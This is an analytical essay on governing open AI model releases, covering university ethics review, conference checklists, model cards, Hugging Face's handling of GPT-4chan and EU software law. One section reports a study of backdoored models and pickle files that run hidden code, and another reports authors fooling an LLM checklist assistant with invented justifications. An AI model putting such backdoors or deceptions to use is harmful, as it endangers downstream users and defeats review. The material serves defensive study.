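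HAI's submission describes the work as demanding time and expertise. It gives no hours, but the first-year figures allow a rough estimate. Two readers for each of 35 small proposals makes 70 readings, or about five for each of the 15 panel members. If a reading took two hours including comments, each member spent a day or two on them, plus the meeting. A university could manage that for 35 funded projects, but not for every model its students upload. The submission also advises the NSF to add one or two reviewers to existing panels, since a separate process may take more time.

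The ESR is still running. The call for Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, which offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000, requires a one-page statement and lists the panel's recommendation among the selection criteria. Stanford reported in 2023 that several large technology companies were using the process as a model. No later evaluation has repeated the first-year survey with a comparison group, so after six years the best evidence of the ESR's effect on researchers comes from 23 projects.

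### Expertise, delay and control

A university committee may not know enough to judge an AI model. The federal policy requires each review entity to have expertise in life sciences but not in machine learning. Its list of fields for the national body includes veterinary medicine, law enforcement and cybersecurity, but not AI. Stanford can draw on some of the world's leading AI researchers, but most universities cannot.

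Supporters can reply that a committee doesn't need an expert in every field, as long as it knows when to call one. Under the European Union's Horizon 2020 research funding programme, for example, applicants completed an ethics checklist, and two or more independent experts screened proposals that needed a closer look, as *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes. Small universities could share a similar panel. This would work if only a few projects needed specialists, which the earlier evidence on biological models suggests, but somebody would still have to pay the specialists.

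Delay hurts small teams most, because their projects are short. The national biology body may take 90 days, nearly three-quarters of the 123 days that the median project lasted in Hao and colleagues' survey. The ESR's one or two weeks are much easier to accept, especially since applicants are already waiting for a grant decision. A sensible scheme would therefore clear most projects within days, using a short form, and keep the long review for cases like the toxic-chemicals tool. But a university that fears losing all its federal funding might send every project to the long review.

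The ESR also has little control once HAI has paid out the money. The founders planned to look at each project again when researchers filed their annual grant reports. But a small grant lasts a year, and under the 2026 call the report is due thirty days after the grant ends. By then the weights may have been on Hugging Face for months. AI projects also change direction quickly, so the model a student uploads may differ greatly from the one in the proposal. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) make a related complaint about medical research in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*. They think advance approval has become a formality for some, and they would add a review afterwards.

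For open-weight models, a review after release comes too late to prevent harm, though the committee might learn something from it. The better remedy is a second, shorter check just before upload, when the team knows what it has built and can still keep it private. The university would need a rule that covers releases as well as grants, and would need to enforce it on work that requires no grant, such as a week of fine-tuning on GPUs the department already owns. The ESR has no leverage over such work.

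A university reviewing its own staff also has a conflict of interest, because it wants grants, publications and a good reputation. Zurich initially defended publication even after its own commission's warnings had proved right. Adding outside members to the review committee and publishing its decisions would help. The new federal policy goes further by taking the final recommendation on risky biology away from the university.

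Hobbyists have no institution to review their work, though unaffiliated users made the models behind more than a third of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues traced. Even at Stanford, a doctoral student with her own project can get a review through the grant process only if her supervisor applies, because only faculty members can lead an HAI application. The Stanford Daily reports that the ESR has also taken requests from researchers outside that process.

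Supporters can fairly answer that a rule for universities doesn't also have to cover hobbyists. Universities produce most of the documented biological models, so a board that covered only academics would still reach many of the releases that worry biosecurity experts. Universities could also advise outsiders. i2Insights (2026), a blog on research practice, suggests replacing some formal ethics review with drop-in sessions and anonymous hotlines, and a volunteer with a worrying model could use either without belonging to the university. But these services would be voluntary, and most of the people who used them would already be careful.

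## The case for checklists that authors complete themselves

Supporters of self-completed checklists would ask everyone who submits a paper or uploads a model to answer a short list of questions about risks and safeguards, and to publish the answers without needing approval first. This approach can include volunteers who have no ethics board and no grant to lose.

Checklists can cover more projects than a committee could review. Stanford's panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, received 21,575 papers for its main programme in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). It required a completed checklist with every 2025 submission. If the form takes an author two hours, that is a small part of even a short project. The checklist also adds little work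 for the conference, because its volunteers read the papers anyway.

Supporters also expect the questions to build habits without a regulator. A student who expects a question about misuse may think about misuse while still choosing her data. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the main conferences on language technology, advises authors to read its checklist early for this reason. Sceptics expect authors to learn only which answers reviewers accept.

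Bernstein and colleagues point out that voluntary checklists reach only the researchers who choose to use them. Conferences can reach more researchers because academics want to publish in them, and several have required authors to answer ethics questions for years.

### From an essay to a form

In 2020 NeurIPS told authors to add a broader impact statement on the good and bad effects their work might have on society. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. The statements covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, among other topics, and varied a good deal in specificity and certainty. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all the papers at the conference and concluded that authors needed clearer guidance and better incentives.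 Both studies analysed what people wrote, so they don't show whether writing it changed anyone's research.

The conference also tried out ethics review that year, on thirteen papers. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2021), the organisers rejected four of them because of ethical concerns and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as removing a problematic dataset. This is hard to reconcile with *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022), which reports that NeurIPS could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone until 2021.

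In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the essay with a checklist, taking some of the questions from an earlier reproducibility checklist, model cards and other conferences' ethics forms (NeurIPS, 2021). The current version has 16 questions, most of them about whether other people could understand and repeat the work. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and add a short justification. The template reproduced in *FormCoach* (2025) warns that the conference will reject any paper without a checklist before review. But NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that an honest "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about possible harm.

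Question 11 matters most for model releases. The current wording, reproduced in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), asks authors to describe safeguards for "data or models that have a high risk for misuse", such as pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. According to the guidelines beneath the question, authors should release such models with "necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use", such as rules that users must accept or safety filters. The guidelines acknowledge that effective safeguards are difficult and ask for an honest effort.

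The question doesn't define a high risk, so it leaves the most important judgement to the author. Its examples don't help much, because they would include a harmless language model with a few million parameters. The doctoral student who fine-tuned a model on virus genomes could answer "not applicable" in good faith if she had never considered who else might want it.

Two papers show how much the answers vary. *Learnable Low-Rank Polynomial Sketch for Effective Linear Attention* (2026) concerns a cheaper way for language models to process text, and its entire justification for question 11 is "The paper has no such risk". That is probably true, but a reader can't tell how much thought went into it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) studies models that control robots, and its authors released tools that work on the models' internal activity. They explain that the tools are useless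 without the robot models, which people must obtain separately under their own licences, and that they don't believe anyone could use the tools to attack real robots. Under the previous question, they had listed malicious steering of a model as a risk. A reviewer might doubt that these two answers are consistent, but they contain specific claims that the reviewer can question.

### What happens to a worrying paper

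After authors complete the checklist, their paper gets an ethics review only if one of the ordinary reviewers, or the area chair who supervises them, flags it as a possible breach of the conference's Code of Ethics. Ethics reviewers then describe the risks and suggest changes, and the authors can reply. In 2026, each ethics reviewer handled up to five papers, mostly between 6 and 20 July.

Ethics reviewers cannot reject papers, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases, regardless of scientific merit. NeurIPS (2026) describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and says that authors whose papers it rejected in the past received detailed guidance and an invitation to resubmit. But the handbook also allows the conference to investigate a paper even after publication, withdraw its published status and inform the authors' universities.

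None of these measures would withdraw a model that has already been released. NeurIPS lets authors post a paper before or during review, and its process doesn't stop them from posting the weights too. A student who uploads her model with the first draft in May will hear from an ethics reviewer in July at the earliest.

The table shows how many papers the process has caught. The counts of flagged papers for 2022 and 2023 come from NeurIPS (2023).

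| Year | Papers submitted | Flagged | Most serious outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 reviewed | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.4%) | 4 dataset papers recommended for rejection or conditions |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | Not reported |

The first row is not comparable with the others because in 2020 NeurIPS sought ethics reviews only for papers it was otherwise likely to accept. The 2022 count is also uncertain. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gives figures that add up to 500. Whichever count is right, NeurIPS almost never rejects a paper for ethical reasons.

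That could mean that nearly all the papers were acceptable or that the process missed the bad ones. The best evidence comes from 2021, when NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees to see how far their decisions agreed. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 23 of the original copies and 22 of the duplicates, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 ÷ 882), so the reviewers were responding to real features of the papers. But when one committee flagged a paper, there was only about a one-in-eight chance that the other did too.

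The specialists disagreed too. Of the papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35%, and they disagreed on whether there was one in about another 26%. In roughly a third of cases, one reviewer thought the authors had acknowledged the problem and the other thought they hadn't. The chairs also ran late keyword searches and found papers that nobody had flagged, including some that used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them and some on generating faces or voices.

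The checklist did little to fix this. It pointed ethics reviewers to the passages where authors discussed harm, but Bengio and colleagues report that these pointers "were not enough" and that reviewers had to read the whole paper to judge it. They still count the year as a partial success because authors replied to 31% of the ethics reviews and some made significant improvements. All eight conditionally accepted papers were eventually published.

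In 2022 reviewers flagged 115 papers in the main programme without choosing a category of concern. The chairs checked them by hand and found no apparent issue in 103. Papers about datasets had more problems. Luccioni and colleagues confirmed ethical issues in 31 of the 81 flagged, and judged 25 of those serious and four severe. Most of the problems they list concern consent, privacy and copying data from websites, rather than the weapons and cyberattacks covered by frontier safety frameworks.

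The share of dataset papers that reviewers flagged then fell from 25% in 2022 to 11% in 2023. NeurIPS interpreted the drop as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. If so, it would support the habit-building argument. But reviewers may instead have become less quick to flag papers, since by Luccioni and colleagues' count, 50 of the 81 dataset papers flagged in 2022 had no apparent problem.

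### The language and security conferences

ACL Rolling Review's checklist covers similar topics, with more emphasis on data. Authors report whether they discussed the potential risks of their work, checked their data for personal information and offensive content, documented what they made and stated its intended use. The guidance on risk mentions ways to monitor misuse and gated release, in which people must apply for access to a model. Authors may answer "no" to any question if they explain why. ACL rejects a paper without review only if its authors systematically fail to point to a relevant passage or give a reason.

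A self-completed checklist is a reasonable requirement for a small team. A student who can't find the licence for an old dataset can say so on the checklist and carry on, but she has to recognise what she hasn't done, and readers can see the omission.

ACL separates the checklist from ethics review even more clearly than NeurIPS. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) tell reviewers not to request a full ethics review just because a checklist is incomplete. They also complain that most flags arrive with no justification, or with "None" in the justification box. Ethics reviewers may consult the checklist, but ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* says the paper "should stand on its own".

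ACL's ethics chairs screen flagged papers before anyone writes a full review, and this seems to help. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) record 391 flagged papers, of which the chairs sent 75, about one in five, for full review. The report lists 56 outcomes: one paper with no issue, 24 with minor issues, 27 with major ones and four that the committee recommended rejecting. So the papers the chairs sent on nearly always had an issue, whereas at NeurIPS in 2021 both specialists found nothing in a third of the papers they received. The two conferences may define an issue differently, but an hour of a chair's time seems to save a reviewer several hours.

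USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, asked for much more. For its 2026 meeting, it required every paper to include an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations". By default, authors had to identify everyone their research might affect, including society at large, and describe the harms they had and hadn't managed to reduce. They also had to explain separately why they decided to do the research and to publish it. The guidelines state that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to publish. IRB approval did not excuse authors from this analysis, because USENIX doesn't expect university boards to understand security research.

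Of the three conferences' forms, this one comes closest to addressing the doctoral student's problem, because it would make her write down why she was releasing the model as well as what was in it. Authors might need that prompt. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that ethical discussion in security papers is often inadequate, perhaps because authors are unaware of what their work could lead to.

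The conference first required an ethics section for its 2025 meeting. It rejected more than 20% of the papers in the first submission round, mainly because the section was missing, according to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues. The chairs counted 245 rejections for breaking submission rules of all kinds in that round and 105 in the next. Authors evidently learned to include the section, but the counts don't measure how hard they thought while writing it.

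Hantke and colleagues analysed 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, half of them senior. Several of the researchers warned that too many rules would lead authors to merely comply, by having a language model write their ethics section. The sample is small, and people who agree to an hour's interview about ethics probably care about it more than most. Still, the warning is easy to believe, because a chatbot can write a plausible page about stakeholders in seconds and an author could paste it in without reading it.

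The same study offers some support for a lighter approach. Ethics-related words were almost absent from papers at these four conferences until the late 2000s. By 2024 they appeared in 22% of accepted papers, before any of the conferences had made an ethics section compulsory. Other developments could have contributed to the rise, including the scandal over the Linux patches from Minnesota, which were the subject of a paper accepted by one of the four conferences. Research on human users, which tends to mention ethics anyway, may also have become more common. Hantke and colleagues therefore treat the trend as background rather than as evidence for their argument.

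USENIX has since made the appendix "strongly encouraged" rather than mandatory for its 2027 meeting, whose first deadline was in August 2026 (*Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers*, 2026). The organisers expect most papers to use established methods and need little ethical analysis, and they want authors and reviewers to save their effort for work with new or substantial risks. Reviewers will still judge the ethics of every paper and may ask authors for more information.

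That rule is proportionate and should reduce the boilerplate. But it also brings back the problem with question 11 at NeurIPS, because authors must recognise for themselves that their project is risky. A better compromise might be to still require all authors to state in one line whether their work carries a new or substantial risk, and ask for the full page only if they say yes.

### Getting a machine to check the answers

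*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reports a trial at NeurIPS 2024 that used a language model to check the forms. Authors could submit a draft before the deadline, and the assistant compared each checklist answer with the paper and suggested improvements. Authors volunteered 234 papers. In a survey afterwards, more than 70% of respondents found the assistant useful, and 70% planned to revise their paper or their answers. Some authors made substantial changes between their first and second drafts.

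These numbers are encouraging for a tool that costs very little per paper, but the authors had chosen to take part and there was no comparison group. Of 52 problems that authors reported, 20 were inaccurate comments and 14 were excessive strictness. Language models have improved a lot since 2024, so a trial today would probably produce fewer mistakes.

The trial's other weakness is one that better models would not remove. The researchers found that an author could get a more favourable assessment by inventing justifications. The assistant could check whether an answer was complete and agreed with the paper, but not whether the author had done the work described. If the student writes that she tested her model on questions about dangerous viruses and it failed them all, the tool will accept her answer whether or not she ran the test. Checking her claim would require access to both the model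 and the test.

### Forms for releasing a model

People who release models, including those who never write a paper, can answer similar questions in a model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to state who made the model, its licence, what it should and shouldn't be used for, which data they trained and tested it on, and how well it performed, with separate results for different groups of people or conditions. The card should also cover ethical considerations, such as possible harms and what the developer did about them, and end with any remaining warnings.

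A doctoral student who chose her model's data and ran its tests could complete most of the checklist in an afternoon. The section on harms is harder because, although she knows what she built the model to do, a virologist would have a better idea of what else it could do.

The largest study of how developers document their models is *What's documented in AI?* (2024), in which Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left out the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. The limitations and evaluation sections cover where a model fails and how well it works, which somebody deciding whether to rely on it would most want to know.

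Documentation across the site was worse than the audit found, because the audit covered only models that had a card and many had none. Most of the heavily downloaded models did have one, so a typical download was better documented than a typical model. The audit dates from 2024, but Epoch AI's newer survey suggests that the gap in risk documentation persists, at least among biological models.

As an experiment, Liang and colleagues then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found that weekly downloads tended to rise afterwards. If the effect is real, it gives volunteers a selfish reason to document their work, which may persuade them more than an appeal to duty. However, the link was only moderate, and 42 popular models are a poor guide to the many that hardly anyone downloads. The experiment also measured popularity rather than safety, and clear instructions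 would presumably attract more users to a dangerous model too.

Two longer guides cover more than the card. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), by Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, catalogues more than 250 tools and resources for a project's stages, from choosing data, through training and testing, to documentation, licensing and release. It suits small developers because it directs them to existing software, such as a program for finding personal data or a standard set of tests. Longpre and colleagues also found that tools for evaluating and monitoring models do not meet real needs well, and that safety evaluations are often hard to reproduce.

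Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, universities and campaign groups, published its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in 2023. A developer selects the kind of model she has and how she plans to release it, and gets a matching list of practices. The list is lighter for a narrow model than for a frontier one. For frontier models, the guidance advises developers to start with restricted access before they consider publishing the weights. Unlike the Cheatsheet, which is the same for everyone, the guidance therefore ties duties to risk, but many of its practices assume an organisation with staff.

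The table gives a rough judgement of what the student could do alone with the main tasks from the two guides.

| Task | Could one person do it? |
|---|---|
| Describe the data, intended uses and known limits | Yes, in an afternoon |
| Choose a licence and list forbidden uses | Yes, but she can rarely enforce them |
| Estimate the energy used in training | Yes, with a free calculator |
| Run public tests of ability and safety | Yes for a few, but a good result proves little |
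| Get outsiders to attack the model before release | Only with volunteers or a grant |
| Watch how people use the model | Not once they have downloaded it |
| Collect reports of problems and respond | Yes, while she still maintains the project |
| Withdraw the model | She can delete the page but not the copies |

The checklist tasks that a developer can do alone mostly consist of writing down what she already knows. This is useful and a fair minimum to ask of nearly anyone. It is probably enough for most models. For the few that could help somebody make a weapon, the useful tasks require other people, and a checklist can't provide them. If the questions are good, though, she can at least learn from answering them that she needs help. METR's template for less advanced developers calls for considerably more than this minimum.

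### Can better forms answer the critics?

Bernstein and colleagues object that conferences enforce their rules only at the end of a project, when researchers have already settled on their data and methods. They propose reviewing projects before funding them instead. Supporters of checklists reply that most researchers submit papers repeatedly, so they will know the questions when they start their next project. USENIX's 2026 guidelines also tell authors to start thinking about ethics as early as possible. Under those guidelines, it is unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then write up how others might avoid it.

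The reply is fair for an experienced lab but weaker for a first-year student who opens the form on the night of the deadline. For releases, though, just before upload is a useful time to question the student, whether by form or through a university committee. A form on the upload page would reach the student then, while a form attached to a paper may come months later.

Authors write boilerplate partly because of how the questions are worded. A question about "high risk for misuse" asks for an opinion, and almost everyone has a favourable opinion of their own work. A form could instead ask whether the training data included viruses that infect humans, whether the author removed or weakened a safety measure in the original model, and whether anyone can download the weights. An author can answer each of these in a word, and most would finish in a minute. Someone with a worrying model would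 have to either admit it or lie, whereas the present wording lets her avoid the subject. Short answers would no longer suggest carelessness, because three "no"s would be a complete assessment of a model that sorts film reviews.

Answers to factual questions are also easier to check. Nobody routinely verifies them now, and the critics are right that a dishonest author has little to fear. A conference could run random audits like those in the new federal policy on dangerous biology, but on a much smaller scale. Auditing one per cent of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 would mean checking about 216, fewer than the 265 papers flagged in 2021, and the conference found reviewers for almost all of those. Asking for the test results behind the answers would catch only a few false ones, but every author would know they might be audited, and NeurIPS already has penalties that would hurt a career.

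Audits would do nothing about people who never submit a paper, including many of the unaffiliated developers on Hugging Face. A conference also has no power over the doctoral student if she uploads her model without writing it up. Supporters of checklists can point out that anyone can fill in a model card, but a volunteer who leaves the limitations section blank loses nothing except perhaps some downloads. A checklist would bind these developers only if the website where they upload a model refused to publish it until they had completed the form.

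## The case for placing duties on hosting platforms and software foundations

Hugging Face could change one web page to require everyone who uploads a model to answer a few factual questions about its risks. This would reach doctoral students, hobbyists and large companies, including people who never deal with a university or a conference. Supporters of platform duties want to use this kind of leverage more widely. They would assign each duty to whoever has the knowledge and control to carry it out, so the organisations that distribute, maintain or deploy a release would do what its author cannot.

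Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that lawmakers too often picture a single company that develops a product, controls its distribution and governs what happens afterwards. Open-source development often doesn't work that way. Slater wants obligations to reflect an actor's "actual knowledge and control", not an exemption from regulation for open source.

### Who knows and who controls

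Before the doctoral student uploads her model, she knows more about it than anyone else and controls it completely. Afterwards, Hugging Face controls the download page, and a company that builds a product on the model knows who its customers are and how they use it. The principle therefore gives her substantial duties before release and very few after it.

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a well-known argument for looking beyond a model's developer in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that a model usually lacks the information it would need to prevent misuse. For example, a phishing email asks someone to click on a link, and its text may look like any other message about a work deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. The only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails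 would be to have it refuse to write any emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences against misuse outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. They would also require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do this, but Hugging Face can only count downloads and can't see what people do with a model on their own computers.

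They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts many of their points but argues that some safety measures do belong in the model and that deciding which ones takes care. Evo 2 supports the reply, because no website or DNA supplier could have removed the dangerous viruses from its training data later.

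Actual knowledge is also a risky basis for a duty, because people can choose not to find things out. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this problem in companies. A developer that builds a good test of hacking ability may have to admit that it is releasing a model useful to hackers, so it has a reason not to build the test. A volunteer whose duties began only when she knew of a risk would have the same reason not to look for one. It would be fairer to hold her to what she knew or could easily have found out, such as whether her data included viruses that infect humans.

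### GPT-4chan

In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a model called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned an open model, GPT-J, on posts from 4chan's /pol/, an anonymous message board where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. He then used the model to run bots that posted on the same board while posing as people. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, according to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI.

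Kilcher uploaded the model to Hugging Face after running it on a live forum. In the model card, he warned that it would very likely produce hate speech and strongly recommended against deploying it without strict limits. A rule that only required authors to document their models would have allowed the upload.

A platform's first tool is its content rules, which set out what authors may upload and give staff a basis for acting. Hugging Face had to work out much of its position while the model was online. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote in KCramer's public thread on the model's page, *Decision to Post*, that the company was "still just scratching the surface" of ethics review.

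Platforms also need reports from users, since no platform can review everything it hosts. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, alerted a Hugging Face employee on Twitter on the day the video about the model appeared. She argued that no ethics board would have approved the experiment, which exposed forum users, many of them probably teenagers, to abuse without their consent. But Kilcher had already told the company about the model a few weeks before the release. One of its staff later wrote that they should have asked him to wait.

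At first, Hugging Face let people keep downloading the model as long as the card and the video clearly described its problems, but turned off the widget that let visitors try it in a browser. Delangue thought the field could learn from the model, partly because it had beaten GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness. The Gradient found this unconvincing because all the models compared did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version of the test. Other users pointed out that the widget was less dangerous than the downloadable weights, because it produced one message at a time, whereas somebody with the weights could produce thousands.

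Oakden-Rayner suggested copying medicine, where researchers who want sensitive data describe their project and sign an agreement. For one well-known dataset, they must also pass an ethics course first. Hugging Face was already building gated downloads, which require users to meet an author's conditions before they get the files. It rushed to release the feature and turned it on for GPT-4chan.

Soon afterwards Hugging Face blocked downloads altogether. In Kilcher's thread *Conditions for availability*, a staff member explained that the block was indefinite because they could not find a licence or gate that would restrict the model to research. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and others had put copies on the Internet Archive and shared them by torrent, a way of passing files directly between users. Hugging Face made Kilcher remove the checksums on the model's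 page, which let people verify those copies, but it let him keep a link to his project's website, even if that site explained where to get the model.

Most AI researchers who commented were critical. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a statement condemning the deployment, and hundreds of researchers and developers signed it. Kilcher replied that nobody had shown him a concrete harm that people could not also cause with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that of existing tools. It has some merit, but the fine-tuning had saved anyone who wanted a hate-speech bot a good deal of work. The Gradient also notes that Kilcher could have kept the model useful for research by asking interested scientists to email him.

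Hugging Face used nearly every tool available to it, but in the wrong order. An access gate would have helped most if it had been in place before the first download, and the company had a few weeks' notice in which it could have asked for one.

Hugging Face now lets authors gate their models and approve access requests by hand, so a small lab can cheaply provide the simpler forms of managed access for biological tools. In 2023, Hugging Face also adopted a new content policy with consent as a central principle. Since 2021, GitHub has explicitly allowed security research that could also help attackers, but it does not let people use the site to support attacks in progress. These rules are easiest to apply to content that is obviously harmful. A model trained on virus genomes looks like any other file of numbers, so platform staff would need the author to tell them what it can do.

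### Do warnings reach users?

Hugging Face also displays results from outside security scanners, including one from Protect AI. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a scanner had flagged and traced what happened to them afterwards. Some use the pickle file format, which can run hidden code on a user's computer as soon as a program loads the file. Others contain backdoors, hidden changes that make the model misbehave when it receives a particular input.

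The team searched GitHub for each model's exact name, then looked for fine-tuned versions and public demonstration apps on Hugging Face.

| Where the flagged models turned up | Count |
|---|---|
| Flagged models named in at least one GitHub project | 3,757 (22.1%) |
| GitHub projects that name one | 5,040 |
| Places in the code that name one | 21,313 |
| Software packages from those projects | 185 |
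| Models fine-tuned from a flagged model | 419 |
| Demonstration apps that refer to one | 1,239 |

One small model that detects whether a text is positive or negative has more than 655,000 downloads. It appears in 449 projects and 82 apps, and developers have fine-tuned 24 models from it. Only four of those have moved to a safer file format.

Nguyen and colleagues then examined 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, excluding test files, and traced what the code did with each flagged name. None of the recurring patterns included a check of where a model had come from or whether somebody had altered it. The team also found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that the model's flaw might affect. Of these, 553 lacked the relevant protection, and in 261 of those the developer had omitted or switched off an available safeguard.

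These figures show that many projects refer to flagged models, but they are weaker evidence that warnings fail. The study has no data on whether developers saw a warning and no comparison of flagged models with similar unflagged ones, so the warnings may have deterred many other people. A scanner can be wrong, and a model's name in a file doesn't prove that anyone ran the model, let alone that an attacker exploited it. The model named most often is one that Hugging Face made for testing software.

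Still, a developer may never see a warning on a model's page, because she can download the files by typing the model's name into her program. Nguyen and colleagues suggest moving the warning into the download software, which could prompt her to confirm before it continues. Many AI frameworks rely on the same few download functions, several of them Hugging Face's own, so changing those functions would reach a large share of developers. Developers of ordinary software already get similar alerts, such as those GitHub's Dependabot sends when a project depends on a package with a known flaw.

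Better warnings would help people avoid faulty models, but they would not stop anyone who wants a dangerous one. Labeling a model as unusually good at hate speech might even help such a person find it.

### The EU's three groups

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the most developed law that gives open-source developers different duties depending on their role. It covers the security of software and connected devices.

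| Group | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial developers | People who publish open-source software without making money from it, or who contribute code to somebody else's project | None |
| Open-source software stewards | Organisations, such as some foundations, that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use | A security policy, cooperation with authorities and some reporting |
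| Manufacturers | People or companies that supply software under their own name as a commercial activity | Risk assessment, secure design, checks on components, security updates and reporting |

The Act defines non-commercial activity fairly broadly. A maintainer can publish regular releases, accept money from companies that use her code and take donations, as long as she doesn't intend to make a profit. She may become a manufacturer if she charges for the software, uses it to sell something else or requires users to hand over personal data for unrelated purposes. A non-profit doesn't count as a manufacturer if it spends all its earnings after costs on its non-profit aims. The Act's treatment of regular releases is clearer than that of the AI Act's research exemption.

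The European Commission published non-binding guidance on 27 July 2026, and Jones Day expects national authorities to rely on it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells, which reviewed the draft, says that responsibility for an open-source project falls on whoever publishes and controls it, and that volunteers are not responsible just because they have permission to change the code.

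Stewards must be legal entities, so an individual volunteer can't be one. Likely examples are the Eclipse, Linux and Apache foundations, according to BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's obligations* (2026). A steward must write a security policy that encourages developers to build secure software and to record, fix and share information about vulnerabilities. It must help the authorities reduce risks and show them the policy if they ask. If it is involved in developing the software and learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, give details within 72 hours and file a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also report serious incidents that affect the computer systems it provides for development. According to the European Commission, authorities cannot fine a steward for breaking these rules.

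Manufacturers have most of the duties, including for code they did not write. A company that builds a volunteer's program into its product must check that the program doesn't make the product insecure. If it finds a flaw, it must tell the maintainer, fix the problem in its own product and share any fix it has written. It must normally handle vulnerabilities for at least five years. The maintainer gets any such fix for free and is not bound by the company's deadlines. This illustrates the knowledge-and-control principle, because the company knows where it uses the code and has paying customers to cover the cost.

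In practice, the Act puts duties on foundations and commercial users but few on hosting platforms, which may disappoint supporters of platform duties. Hosting open-source software is not in itself commercial supply, so GitHub does not become a distributor just because people download code from it. Hosting can count as part of a steward's support, but a steward must also support particular products and keep them viable.

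### What took effect in September 2026

The EU Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). Their duties on design, component checks and updates start on 11 December 2027.

Stewards' reporting duties probably begin in December 2027, although TechTarget includes stewards in the September date. Article 24 extends the reporting duties to them, and the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA* lists that article as applying from December 2027. Springlex's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* shows that only Article 14, which covers manufacturers, began to apply on the September date. A cautious foundation could still start reporting now.

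Many people who will have to comply have not heard of the Act. In a Linux Foundation survey, 66% of respondents were unfamiliar with it, up from 62% in 2025, and the figure was nearly 72% in the United States and Canada.

The Cyber Resilience Act has no general exception for AI. A company that sells an AI agent that connects to other devices or networks has the same duties and deadlines as any other software maker. If the AI Act classes the product as high-risk, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, and documenting this properly, also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. A volunteer who publishes a free agent has no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. It is less clear whether a file of weights counts as software on its own, because that Act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers that code loads.

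The Act covers product flaws that attackers can exploit. A pickle file that takes over a user's computer has such a flaw. GPT-4chan did not, because it wrote hateful posts as its author had trained it to. A biological model that gives accurate answers about dangerous viruses also has no such flaw. The Act offers a useful way to divide duties among developers, stewards and companies, but it does not cover the misuse that frontier safety frameworks address.

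### Who pays for the damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive divides financial responsibility in a similar way. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people for damage from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not at fault.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's code into a medical app and a fault in that code injures a patient, the directive lets the patient claim from the company but not from the volunteer. The volunteer may still be liable under ordinary negligence law, but the company is more likely to have insurance, so the patient has a better chance of being paid by the company. If the patient had instead downloaded the volunteer's program directly and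 used it at home, there might be no manufacturer to claim from.

### California's age law

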